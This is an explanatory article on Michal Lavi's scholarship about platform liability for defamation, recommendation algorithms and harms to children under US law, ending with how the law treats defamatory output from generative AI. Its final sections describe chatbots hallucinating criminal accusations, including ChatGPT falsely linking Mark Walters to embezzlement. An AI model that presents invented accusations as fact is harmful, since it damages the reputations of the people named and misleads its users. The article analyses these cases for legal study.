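# Michal Lavi on legal liability for defamation and manipulation by generative AI

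## Who is Michal Lavi, and when should a website answer for what its users post?

Michal Lavi is an Israeli legal scholar who studies the liability of online companies for harmful speech, mostly under US law. Her early work is about intermediaries, companies that carry, host, organise or recommend other people's content. Her later articles cover algorithms that choose what each user sees and, since 2023, manipulation by AI and deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings of things that never happened. She earned her doctorate at the University of Haifa. According to Hebrew University, Tal Zarsky supervised her dissertation there on intermediaries' liability for speech torts, which are civil wrongs committed with words. Her *Content Providers' Secondary Liability* (2016) grew out of that dissertation. When her *Taking Out of Context* (2017) appeared, she was a post-doctoral fellow at Hebrew University's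 law faculty and a research fellow at its cyber security centre. In 2018 she published a Hebrew book whose title translates as *Content Intermediaries' Liability for Speech Torts: Social Context, Law and Technology*. In 2024 she held research fellowships at the law school of Zefat Academic College and at the Hadar Jabotinsky Center, which studies financial markets, crises and technology. The author note to her *Eternal Accountability?* (2025) describes her as a senior research fellow at the Jabotinsky Center.

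### Defamation, fault and Section 230

In the United States, a person who sues for defamation must prove a false statement of fact about them, its communication to at least one other person, fault on the speaker's part, and damage to their reputation. Courts presume the damage for some kinds of accusation. The level of fault required depends on who is suing. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts soon extended this rule to other public figures. A speaker is reckless if they seriously doubted the statement but published it anyway; despite the name, actual malice doesn't require spite. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), most states have required private people to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care over the facts.

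A speaker may still have a defence. If the statement is true, the claim fails. Lavi also lists several qualified privileges, including fair comment on public matters and accurate reports of public proceedings. A speaker can lose these privileges by publishing too widely or for an improper purpose. Merely repeating what somebody else said is no defence, and one Texas court considered people who spread a tale as bad as those who start it.

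Online, the person who wrote the words is often anonymous or has no money, so victims turn to the site. Theirs is then a claim of secondary liability: legal responsibility for harm that someone else directly caused, because one helped, encouraged or failed to stop it. Before the internet, the common law sorted companies by how much editorial control they had. Newspapers and broadcasters answered for whatever they printed or aired, whoever wrote it. Bookshops and other distributors answered only if they knew, or should have known, that an item was defamatory. Telephone companies, which had to carry every call, did not answer at all. (Lavi calls the publisher's liability "strict". Since *Gertz* that can usually mean only that a newspaper cannot hide behind the original author, because the plaintiff still has to show fault.)

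Websites fit none of these classes well. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an unidentified user of Prodigy's bulletin board had defamed an investment firm. A New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, which increased its liability, because it screened parts of its service to keep them family-friendly. Congress overrode the decision in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had falsely advertised that a man named Zeran was selling shirts glorifying the Oklahoma City bombing. The federal appeals court held that Section 230 also rules out liability as a distributor, so a site keeps its immunity even if it ignores a victim's complaint.

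Section 230 does not protect users from liability for what they write themselves. Nor does it protect a site from liability for its own words, or for content if the site is even partly responsible for that content's "creation or development". The statute does not define those terms, and much of the later litigation, including the dispute over AI-written text, depends on what they mean.

### The 2016 test: who is talking to whom

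Lavi thinks any uniform rule will be wrong for some sites. Full immunity leaves a site with no reason to act even when it could prevent serious harm. A negligence rule invites hindsight bias, since a judge who knows harm followed will tend to find that the site should have foreseen it. Under the European rule of notice and takedown, a host becomes liable if it keeps illegal material up after learning of it, which lets anyone who dislikes a review get it removed by complaining. She would instead fit the rule to the social setting in which people read the statement.

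The test begins with the ties among a site's users. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter distinguished strong ties, which involve time, emotion, intimacy and mutual favours, from the weak ties between acquaintances. Weak ties spread simple news quickly from one circle to another, while strong ties carry detailed, personal information more slowly, and people tend to believe it. To estimate ties online, Lavi borrows three indicators from the sociologists Gustavo Mesch and Ilan Talmud: how alike the users are, how long their relationships last, and how many areas of life those relationships cover. Under her test, a court would place the site in one of three categories and apply the rule for that category, rather than measure these indicators case by case.

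| Kind of site | Examples | Ties | If the victim takes part in the conversation | If the victim is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle conversation | News comment sections, open message boards | Weak | Site exempt | Site exempt |
| Peer production | Wikipedia, Yelp | Mostly weak | Site exempt | Site exempt |
| Deliberation and community | Forums, blogs, Facebook, Twitter | Often strong | Site exempt | Notice and takedown |

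She connects ties to liability by judging how much harm a false statement will do in each setting and whether the users will correct it themselves, a process she calls private ordering.

Lavi considers the harm from comment sections minor because speakers are mostly anonymous, new remarks soon bury old ones, and readers give them little credit. Her evidence for this is thin, mainly a 2007 poll of internet users, reported in the Israeli press, and some judges' remarks that such postings are no more than pub talk. Her conclusion is also hard to reconcile with her earlier point that posts stay up and search engines find them. An employer who searches for a name may take the comments more seriously than regular readers do. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a news portal's liability for anonymous comments in *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), even though the portal had followed notice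 and takedown.

Lavi accepts that peer production can do great harm. A restaurant's trade, for instance, closely follows its star rating on Yelp. She exempts these sites anyway, because many independent contributors correct one another, through edits on Wikipedia and through rival reviews and votes on Yelp. She mentions the journalist John Seigenthaler, whom a prankster's Wikipedia edit falsely connected with the assassination of John F. Kennedy for four months. She answers that more readers would have led to a correction, so an error that survives has probably done little damage. This answer is too convenient, because a lie that only ten people read can be serious if one of them is about to hire the victim.

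Communities are different because members know one another, believe one another and tend to agree. Lavi still exempts the site when the victim is a member. Members know the group's norms and can reply at once, and they can often use a pseudonym or leave. Where users must give their real names, as on Facebook, they can sue the author. An outsider usually hears of the accusation late, when the group may already have united behind it, and a denial can even strengthen the group's belief. Private ordering fails to protect outsiders, so Lavi would make the site liable if it does not remove the defamatory post once it has notice.

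### The 2017 test: moving a statement out of its setting

Sites also spread posts beyond where their authors put them, by copying them, linking to them, quoting them on a home page or compiling them into lists. Lavi argues that this can do more harm than the original post did. Readers assume that an item somebody picked out deserves attention, and they may think the site is its source. They also give bad news more weight than good, and are more likely to believe what they have heard several times. She therefore makes liability depend on how far the site has taken the statement out of context and on whether the site or its users chose to spread it.

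"Full dissemination" changes the context least. A site might copy every review from another site through an automatic feed, or link to the page. Section 230 should protect the site because readers still see the good reviews along with the bad, and nobody has singled out the defamatory ones.

For "selective dissemination", the difficult middle case, Lavi wants to apply the old distributor's rule, under which a site is liable if it knew or should have known that the item was defamatory. What it should have known depends on the proportion of defamatory material. If a mailing-list operator forwards a mixture of messages and one is defamatory, the operator should not normally be liable. If most of the selection is defamatory but most of the source material was not, a court can infer that the site should have known what it was choosing. Lavi proposes a milder rule for links that lead straight to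 a defamatory passage. The site is liable only if it keeps the link after a complaint and the reader cannot reach the surrounding text by a simple step such as scrolling.

The third form is "adoption", in which the site endorses the accusation or adds a title such as "rip-off". The site is then liable as a speaker and can use a speaker's defences. In all three forms, Lavi would keep the site's immunity if users' votes or requests caused the accusation to spread, provided that the site did not steer them. This condition matters more once an algorithm counts the votes.

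She believes courts could adopt this scheme without new legislation by treating selection and adoption as partial "development" of the content. Most of the rulings she discusses go against this reading. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a man who had lightly edited a defamatory email and sent it to his mailing list was protected if he could reasonably have believed its author meant it for distribution. Judge Gould dissented, arguing that someone who chooses a message to send tells readers it is worth their attention. Lavi's theory is close to that dissent. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), another appeals court protected a gossip site that selected users' submissions and added its own nasty remarks, and rejected the idea that adopting a statement amounts to developing it.

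In *Seaton v. TripAdvisor* (2013), a hotel sued TripAdvisor for ranking it first on a numbered list of America's dirtiest hotels, which the site had compiled from users' ratings. Without applying Section 230, the trial court dismissed the claim because readers would take the list as opinion, and the appeals court agreed. Lavi would have held TripAdvisor liable because a numbered ranking looks like a statement of fact.

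### One accusation under both tests

Suppose that eighty parents who have known one another for years share a group on a social network. One of them writes, falsely, that a local piano teacher steals from pupils' homes. The teacher is not a member. (The case is invented, and the results are inferences from Lavi's rules.)

The group is a community with strong ties and the teacher is an outsider, so notice and takedown applies under the 2016 test. The network is not liable for the time before the teacher complains, or at all if it then deletes the post promptly. If it ignores the complaint, the teacher can sue both the network and the parent. As a private person, the teacher would ordinarily need to prove negligence, not actual malice. If the teacher had belonged to the group, the teacher could sue only the parent.

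Now suppose the network spreads the post. If it copies the group's whole feed to a page for the town, that is full dissemination, and the network is immune under the 2017 test. Suppose instead that an editor picks the post for a weekly email to 20,000 residents. If the other nine items are about lost cats and roadworks, the network probably escapes liability. If all ten are accusations, though perhaps only one post in a hundred in the source groups accuses anyone, a court should find that the editor ought to have known, and the network is liable even though nobody has complained. A headline calling the teacher a thief would make the network a speaker. If members' votes had put the post in the email, the network would be immune again.

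As most courts apply Section 230, the teacher would lose against the network on all of these facts except probably the headline, which is the network's own statement.

The example also shows a change in Lavi's position. In 2016 she rejected negligence as a general rule for sites because it would chill speech, but in 2017 she chose it for selective spreading. The difference is that a site that picks items controls what it passes on, so preventing harm is less of a burden for it than checking everything would be for a host. Lavi concedes that the burden may still be high when a selection mixes defamatory items with others.

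### Would sites delete too much?

The main objection to any such scheme is that liability makes sites delete lawful speech. A site gains almost nothing from a single post, but any post might bring a lawsuit, so the safe response to a complaint is to delete the post without checking whether it is true. The legal scholar Felix Wu calls this collateral censorship, and the court in *Zeran* gave it as a reason for refusing liability based on notice. Lavi does not dispute that this happens. She predicts that notice and takedown would turn review sites into "praise websites", and suspects that legal uncertainty in Europe has already led many sites to switch off readers' comments.

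Lavi replies mostly by limiting where the mechanism can operate. She keeps comment sections and review sites exempt, along with communities when the victim is a member. On liability for spreading statements, she draws on Wu's own explanation that a site suppresses too much because it bears the legal risk of a statement without getting the speaker's benefits. A site that speaks for itself does get those benefits, so the case for immunity is weaker. She argues that immunity also harms speech, because defamation can drive its victims out of public discussion.

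This works better for spreading a post than for hosting it. An editor who is unsure about an accusation can leave it out of the email, and the original post stays up. A network that receives the piano teacher's complaint can only keep the post or delete it, and has no good way to find out whether anyone stole anything. The complaint would quite possibly have removed the post even if the accusation had been true. In explaining why review sites should be exempt, Lavi says that sites cannot determine whether statements are true or false, and it is hard to see why this would be any easier for posts in a parents' group. So for complaints by outsiders, she has limited the over-deletion problem but not solved it.

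### The Bakri ruling

The 2025 article examines the same problem from the side of the person who made the defamatory work. Mohammad Bakri directed and produced the film *Jenin, Jenin* after the battle in the Jenin refugee camp during Israel's Operation Defensive Shield. In *Bakri v. Magnagi*, the Israeli Supreme Court held that the film was defamatory and that the claim was brought in time because copies had remained accessible throughout. It also held Bakri liable for someone else's YouTube upload, reasoning that he could have foreseen it and, as owner of the rights, could have stopped it with a demand letter.

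Lavi welcomes the award against Bakri for his own publication but objects to both extensions. If the time limit for suing starts to run only once the maker has removed the recordings from circulation, liability may last forever. She would have courts award victims separate compensation for each publication and order websites and search engines to remove what remains online. She also argues that the maker is not the person best placed to prevent re-uploads, and that a duty to search the internet for copies would chill speech.

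Notice and takedown would get the film removed but would not compensate anyone. Lavi therefore focuses mainly on making the re-uploader pay. Because that person is often anonymous, she also proposes a legal framework for identifying them, which Israeli law lacks. The site would be liable if it failed to remove the film, but its decision would be easier than in the piano teacher's case because the material would already have been found defamatory, so the site would not have to guess at the truth.

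## Does a platform's liability grow when it steers users and recommends content?

Under Lavi's 2017 test, a site stays immune when its users' votes or requests spread an accusation, provided the site did not steer those users. In four later articles on steering, published between 2018 and 2024, she argues that the more a platform shapes what people post and see, the weaker its claim to be a mere carrier of other people's words. Across these articles, the harm at issue changes from defamation to terrorism, then to false political news, and finally to injuries to children, and the legal test also changes, though not always in the same direction.

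### Evil nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge in 2008 as a design choice that steers people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. They mostly had helpful designs in mind, such as sensible default settings. In *Evil Nudges* (2018), Lavi distinguishes three kinds of design that push people towards defaming others.

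A "focal point" is the name or evident purpose of a site. A site called The Dirty, for example, attracts people who want to post dirt and puts off people who don't. "Channelling and leading" works inside the site, through menus, defaults and filters that users seldom think about. One of Lavi's examples is a hotel review form that offers only two titles, "reasonable hotel" and "awful hotel". "Encouragement" is usually open, as when the student gossip site JuicyCampus told its users to "Keep it juicy". But a platform can also encourage users privately, by identifying its most influential members and sending them an accusation to endorse.

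Lavi returns to Granovetter, whose work on social ties she had used in 2016, to explain how a small push can do great harm. In 1978 he described a person's threshold as the number or share of people who must already be doing something before that person joins in. In his best-known illustration, a crowd of a hundred people has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person at 0 starts a riot, the person at 1 joins, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the person at 0 would riot.

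Lavi argues that nudges help people reach their thresholds. A slogan that makes one hesitant user slightly more willing to repeat a rumour may therefore lead to many more repetitions. A site that has attracted only like-minded people has few members who will object, so the users' own corrections, on which her 2016 exemptions depended, stop working.

This is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of behaviour. She cites an experiment in which students were more likely to get a tetanus jab after researchers gave them a map with the clinic circled, and another in which Facebook users were more likely to vote after seeing that their friends had voted. Neither shows how much defamation a menu or slogan adds. The Dirty presumably also attracts people who would have gossiped elsewhere.

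Lavi borrows two standards from copyright law for the liability rules. Contributory liability applies to someone who knows of a specific wrong and materially contributes to it. Inducement requires an intent to encourage wrongs, but general knowledge that they are happening is enough. The Supreme Court relied on inducement in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), against a company that had distributed file-sharing software to promote copyright infringement.

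| Nudge | Strong form: inducement | Weak form: contributory liability |
|---|---|---|
| Focal point | The Dirty | BadBusiness, a site for complaints |
| Channelling and leading | A menu with only defamatory options | A menu weighted towards negative options |
| Encouragement | "Submit dirt" | "Keep it juicy" |

A strong nudge leaves users little to do on a site except defame somebody. Lavi would have courts presume that a platform using one intended the defamation, and hold it liable for every defamatory post, including those it deletes promptly. A platform using a weak nudge would be liable only if it knew that a particular post was defamatory and kept it up. Lavi treats several weak nudges together as a strong one. She counts charging a fee to remove posts as further evidence of intent. She says the same of recommending illegal content to a particular user, because the platform has then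 replaced the user's choice with its own. Victims will rarely discover a hidden nudge, so she would have courts award higher damages when they do.

Some may object that users can ignore a nudge. Lavi replies that platforms know so much about their users, and exploit their biases so well, that resisting may be very difficult. This reply is stronger for personalised targeting than for slogans. Lavi herself notes that slogans have limited influence and that many users find them a nuisance, yet she proposes the heavier of her two liabilities for explicit slogans.

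Her main legal support is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, denied immunity to a flat-sharing site that made users choose from set menus to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, because the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory answers. But the judges added that a dating site with similar menus would be immune from a libel suit over users' answers, since the menus would not have contributed to the libel. Six years later, another appeals court protected The Dirty itself in the *Jones* case.

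### Terrorism and the equal-service line

In *Do Platforms Kill?* (2020), Lavi applies the argument to terrorism lawsuits. Survivors of attacks and bereaved families had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under US laws that allow damages against those who materially support terrorism. Lavi distinguishes what a platform does for all its users from what it does for a particular user.

Platforms host terrorists' posts, provide tools such as hashtags that help supporters find one another, and sometimes share advertising revenue with the people who post videos. Lavi would attach no special duty to any of these, because the platform offers the same service to all its users and doesn't put terrorists' content first. This reasoning fits revenue sharing badly, because the money helps a terrorist group even if the platform pays other users too. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held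 that Section 230 did not bar the claims about advertising payments, which concerned money rather than publishing, but it dismissed them for lack of detail.

A platform's duty to moderate is limited. If it knows of terrorist speech that the First Amendment does not protect, or of an account belonging to a member of a designated terrorist organisation, it must remove the speech or account or lose its immunity. A platform that loses immunity is liable only if the victim proves a claim.

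Lavi is strictest about algorithmic targeting, which automatically selects content for a particular user based on data about them. Unlike a hashtag, which users have to look up, a recommendation can reach people who never searched for such content. She would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Engineers would have to design the system so that it does not recommend unlawful incitement or introduce users to members of terrorist groups.

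A breach would be negligence, a standard she rejected in 2018 as too open-ended. To make it more predictable, she proposes a safe haven for platforms that adopt agreed safety standards, restrict or monitor algorithms that learn, let outsiders report dangerous recommendations, and explain their systems to regulators. These platforms would be liable only for unlawful recommendations they knew about, or for knowingly failing to fix the code behind them.

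Proving that a platform caused an attack is harder still. Lavi would allow full compensation only in extremely rare cases, such as when a platform knew of a specific call for an attack, left it up, and the attack followed. If somebody other than the author carried it out, the victims would also have to prove that the attacker had seen the call. For other cases she proposes damages for "loss of chance", a doctrine that some courts use in medical malpractice. Suppose a family's loss is $2 million and a court finds a 10% chance that the platform's recommendations made the difference. The family would receive $200,000. Under the ordinary rule, which requires a probability above 50%, it would receive nothing. (The figures are invented.)

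The 10% would be hard to estimate. Doctors have survival rates for patients treated in time and patients treated late, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a recommended video leads a viewer to kill someone. Lavi also acknowledges that US courts are inconsistent about accepting the doctrine.

In May 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided and abetted an ISIS gunman's attack on an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of a man killed in the attack had brought the case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. The Court required knowing and substantial help with the attack itself, and found that the companies had treated ISIS like any other user. It said their recommendation algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content". The same day, it ruled in *Gonzalez*, a case brought by the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks.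 It declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, because the complaint seemed likely to fail under *Taamneh* anyway.

Lavi wrote in 2020 that Section 230 was not the main barrier to these lawsuits, and she turned out to be right. *Taamneh* doesn't rule out her duty of care, because aiding and abetting requires conscious participation and negligence does not. But the ruling weakens her distinction between hosting and targeting. She thinks a service is no longer equal when its algorithm shows each person something different, while the Court thought it is still equal if the algorithm applies the same method to everyone. Both descriptions are accurate, so personalisation alone cannot settle the question of liability.

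### False news, and a retreat on complaints

*Targeting Exceptions* (Lavi, 2021), published a year after the terrorism article, sets out a general rule and uses false political news as the test case. Under this rule, a court would ask how much the platform's conduct changes the context of a message, meaning its apparent source, presentation and audience. It would also ask whether the platform or its users' signals mainly caused that change.

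Hosting a message changes its context only slightly, so the platform stays immune. It also stays immune when it moderates, whether it deletes too much or too little. A recommendation repeats a message, gives it prominence and chooses who sees it, which weakens the case for immunity. Targeted advertising weakens it most. In 2019 the Trump campaign released an advertisement accusing Joe Biden of promising Ukraine money to fire a prosecutor. CNN refused to air it, but Facebook ran it and declined the Biden campaign's request to take it down. On Lavi's reasoning, Facebook should be immune if a user merely posts the accusation, but might not be if it accepts money to show the accusation to the people most likely to believe it. Biden, as a public figure, would still have to prove actual malice.

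The immunity for moderation is broader than anything in her earlier work on defamation. It applies even when someone has reported a post as defamatory, because she thinks complaints are too easy to abuse. That objection also counts against her 2016 rule for online communities. If the 2021 rule governs, the piano teacher in the earlier example can no longer sue the network for ignoring a complaint, and has a claim only if the network itself promoted the post. This is an inference from the two articles. The removal duty for terrorism is easier to defend, at least for accounts, because a platform can check a name against a government list.

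Lavi proposes a duty of transparency instead of liability for moderation. Platforms would have to disclose how they moderate so that people could choose one whose rules suit them. She accepts the call for transparency in President Trump's 2020 executive order on online censorship but rejects its attempt to make immunity depend on neutrality. She argues that platforms that feared losing their immunity would stop moderating and become alike.

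She would also have consumer protection law require algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented studies of the harms an automated system may cause. In her 2020 description, independent auditors and technical experts would examine a platform's algorithms regularly, including after launch, because systems that learn can change in unexpected ways. She preferred this to making platforms obtain a licence first, which would slow down companies that have to move quickly.

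A great advantage of an assessment over a lawsuit is that nobody has to be injured first or prove what caused the injury. Lavi concedes that an assessment would still leave much about the algorithm obscure. When she rejects licences, she also cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman's warning that paperwork can be mistaken for compliance. Auditors' reports seem just as vulnerable to that problem.

### Children and lawful content

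Lavi's *Targeting Children* (2024) discusses two children who died after TikTok allegedly recommended harmful content to them. Chase Nasca took his own life at sixteen. His parents alleged that TikTok had sent him more than a thousand videos about suicide, hopelessness and self-harm, although he had not searched for them. Nylah Anderson died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge", in which people filmed themselves cutting off their own breath. Her mother alleged that TikTok's algorithm had recommended it to her.

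Lavi proposes that platforms owe a duty of care when they design systems that recommend content to children, and that they be liable for harm caused by negligent design. This goes further than her terrorism proposal, which covered only speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Many videos about despair are lawful, and may even comfort an adult who looks for them. In her view, the platform's wrong is using a system that singles out a susceptible child and keeps sending more such videos. She rejects the defence that software chose the videos, because people designed the software to hold children's attention.

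Causation is hard to prove, since a child may watch sad videos because they are already unhappy. Lavi cites Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues, who found a 28.9% increase in suicides among Americans aged ten to seventeen in the month after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a girl's suicide. But that finding cannot separate the effect of Netflix's recommendations from that of the programme itself. Lavi filed a brief supporting a family that had sued Netflix over those recommendations. The trial court treated the claim as an attack on the programme and dismissed it, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal because the family had sued too late.

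A platform's own records are better evidence, because they can show what it sent and whether the child had asked for it. They may not all point the same way. Chase's mother found that he had liked, saved or bookmarked more than 3,000 videos, and a platform will call those his choices. Lavi's 2020 proposal for proportionate damages would fit these cases better than it fits terrorism, although the probability would still be hard to estimate. The person who received the videos is also the person who was harmed, and the claim doesn't depend on a stranger's decision to commit murder. (Applying that proposal here is an inference.)

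On the First Amendment, Lavi argues that algorithmic targeting is not the same as human speech, and that the law can regulate the design of targeting systems. For example, a platform could keep a video available to anyone who searches for it but stop recommending it to thirteen-year-olds.

### The trap in *Anderson*

When Lavi's article appeared, a trial court had dismissed the claim by Nylah Anderson's mother under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, revived much of it. The judges relied on the Supreme Court's decision that July in *Moody v. NetChoice*, where the Court said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's selection of videos was therefore its own speech, not information provided by somebody else, so Section 230 did not protect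 it. The court suggested that the answer might differ if Nylah had found the video by searching, a distinction Lavi had also drawn in 2020.

The Third Circuit's TikTok ruling reached the result Lavi wanted, but its reasoning is awkward for her. She argues that the First Amendment does not bar liability for targeting because targeting is not like human speech, while the court held that Section 230 did not bar liability because targeting was TikTok's own speech. Her argument against Section 230 immunity has a similar problem, since it holds that a platform that targets content helps to develop it.

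Opponents of liability have turned this into their best argument. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), families of people murdered in a racist attack on a Buffalo supermarket claimed that social media had radicalised the gunman. A New York appeals court dismissed the claims 3–2. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects the platform if a recommendation merely passes on what other people have posted, and that the First Amendment protects it if the recommendation is the platform's own expression.

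The wording of Section 230 supports the opponents too. Its definitions expressly cover services whose software can "pick, choose" and "organize" content. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, told the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez* that it protects recommendations. Any platform with more posts than a person can read has to put some of them first, and if that forfeited immunity, very little immunity would be left. Most appeals courts that have considered the question agree that the law protects recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit protected Facebook's recommendations over a dissent whose approach Lavi favours. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that ranking content is part of publishing it, and rejected a claim by the daughter of a pastor whom a white supremacist had murdered in Charleston.

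The argument is weaker for defamation than for the other harms. The First Amendment limits a company's liability for its own defamatory statements but does not abolish it, and newspapers still lose libel cases. If a network's recommendation of the accusation against the piano teacher counts as the network's own speech, the teacher can sue under ordinary defamation law but must prove fault. A parent whose child watched lawful videos has no such established claim. *Anderson* may therefore help defamation victims, Lavi's original subject, more than the children she now writes about.

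The children's cases have made more progress by not focusing on recommendations of particular videos. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, because the industry had not shown that such feeds are always expressive. In 2023, a California trial court allowed negligence claims against several platforms to proceed because the claims concerned the companies' own conduct. In March 2026, the first jury to decide one of those cases found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent towards a young woman who had used their services since childhood.

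That verdict supports Lavi's idea of negligent design, though a jury's decision does not bind other courts. The plaintiff focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, which a jury can find dangerous whatever the videos contain. A claim like Nylah's is different because nobody would have sued TikTok for recommending harmless videos to her. It is therefore difficult to say what was wrong with the algorithm's choice without also saying what was wrong with the video.

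## Who should answer when an AI system makes a defamatory statement?

Lavi does not appear to have written an article on defamation by generative AI. She comes closest in a few pages of her 2024 article on children, where she asks whether a company can escape liability because its algorithm acted on its own. Everything else below about how her tests would treat a chatbot is inferred from her work on websites and recommendations.

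A chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on the request and the patterns in the text its developer trained it on. The result can be fluent, specific and false. A falsehood that the system presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether the piano teacher from the earlier example is trustworthy, and it replies that the teacher has a conviction for theft. The teacher could at least sue the parent who made the accusation on the social network, but in this case nobody had accused the teacher of anything.

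### Fault without an author

A defamation plaintiff has to prove fault, but nobody at the AI company chose the words, and courts have no settled way of attributing a state of mind to software. In his talk *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann asks whether knowledge and recklessness make sense when the "defendant" is a computer system. He also observes that the law already holds corporations, which aren't human either, liable for defamation.

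When the defendant is a corporation, courts consider what the people responsible for publishing the statement knew. In *Sullivan*, stories in the *New York Times*'s own files contradicted parts of an advertisement it had published. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the knowledge themselves. By the same reasoning, a developer does not know that an accusation is false merely because the truth was in the training text. A public figure will therefore struggle to prove actual malice unless somebody at the company has heard about the particular falsehood.

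Private people like the teacher have an easier case, because negligence concerns what the company did. Lavi rejects the excuse that software chose the harmful videos, and adds that companies can limit what an algorithm learns or block particular results. She mentions that Apple's Siri avoids giving medical, legal or spiritual advice, and that OpenAI makes ChatGPT decline some subjects. She would have courts or regulators weigh costs against benefits to decide how much programming, auditing and monitoring is reasonable. She was defending liability for recommendations, but her argument applies at least as well to chatbots, because their developers cannot say that somebody else made the content.

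Another of Lavi's arguments is less helpful to the teacher. To show that the First Amendment does not fully protect algorithmic targeting, she cites scholars who deny that AI output is speech. One of them, Dan Burk, argues that text from a language model has no speaker and therefore no communicative meaning. If he is right, the company has no free-speech defence, but the teacher may have no claim, because defamation requires a statement. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the company communicates with its customers through its product, whatever happens inside the model. Tenzer, in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, looks for fault among the people who create these systems and the users who spread their output, and thinks AI does little to disrupt how defamation is proved.

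### Does Section 230 cover text that AI wrote?

When an AI system invents a criminal conviction, Section 230 seems clearly not to protect the company behind it, because nobody else provided the information. Wyden and Cox, who told the Supreme Court that their law protects recommendations, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during the argument in *Gonzalez*. Fortune (2025) quoted an expert who thought the protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", but added that no court had definitively settled the question. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to expressly exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

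The law firm Crowell & Moring makes the opposing case in *The Pipe Not the Posts*, relying on rulings that protect recommendations, such as *Force*. But the firm says this protection depended on Facebook not having created the content. That condition favors a chatbot that finds and repeats somebody's post much more than one that makes up a criminal conviction.

Many real systems do something in between. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), argue that both immunity and liability depend on the technical details of the system. For example, the chatbot could answer the question about the piano teacher in three ways. It might copy a parent's post word for word and link to it, which is close to what a search engine does. It might summarise ten posts and drop the words "I heard that", presenting a rumour as fact. Or it might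 produce the accusation with no source at all. The company's case for immunity is strong if the chatbot copies the post and weak if the accusation has no source, and courts could reasonably disagree about the summary.

Lavi's 2017 test would separate these cases in much the same way, because it depends on how far a site has moved a statement out of its context. Why the chatbot chose that post would also matter. If the teacher had forty friendly reviews and the system picked out the single accusation, the company could hardly attribute that choice to the parent's question.

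Henderson and his co-authors also warn that liability rules affect how engineers build these systems. If a company risks liability for summarising sources but not for copying them, it has a reason to make its chatbot repeat unreliable sources verbatim, which might be worse for the teacher than a careful summary.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first major American ruling on a hallucinated accusation did not apply Section 230. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. BCLP's *AI and Your Business Libel Risks* recounts what happened next according to the complaint of Mark Walters, a radio host and commentator on gun rights. Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to the foundation's court filing and asked for a summary. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced one that falsely said Walters had been involved in embezzlement.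 Riehl concluded that it was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three grounds on which the court rejected the claim, each sufficient on its own. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts, because Riehl knew ChatGPT's limitations and had seen repeated warnings that it might be wrong. This ground matters most for other cases, but it is also the most doubtful. A newspaper could not escape libel claims by printing "some of this may be false" on every page, and companies sell chatbots largely on the quality of their answers. Tedone expects the court's assumption to become harder to defend as people rely more on AI at work. Bloomberg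 Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises companies that disclaimers alone are not enough.

Walters also failed to prove fault, under either negligence or the actual malice standard that applied to him as a public figure. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew could make such mistakes. Accepting that argument would turn negligence into strict liability, because every developer would be liable for every defamatory error, however careful the developer had been. A future plaintiff will need to identify a precaution the company should have taken but did not.

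Finally, Walters could not show any harm the law would compensate. The only person who read the accusation did not believe it. Tedone thinks a claimant in England would have a similar problem, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation.

Lavi's 2016 categories depend on ties among a site's users, so they do not fit this dispute, in which Riehl was interacting only with a program. Her 2017 test fits better. ChatGPT attributed an accusation to a real court filing that did not contain it, which changes the context even more than a site does when it adopts a user's post. OpenAI would therefore be a speaker, with a speaker's defences. Her exception for users' requests would not protect OpenAI, because Riehl had asked for a summary, not an accusation. But speakers are liable only if they are at fault, and there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of this falsehood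 when ChatGPT produced it. On this reading, Lavi's approach leads to the court's result but gives the disclaimers less weight.

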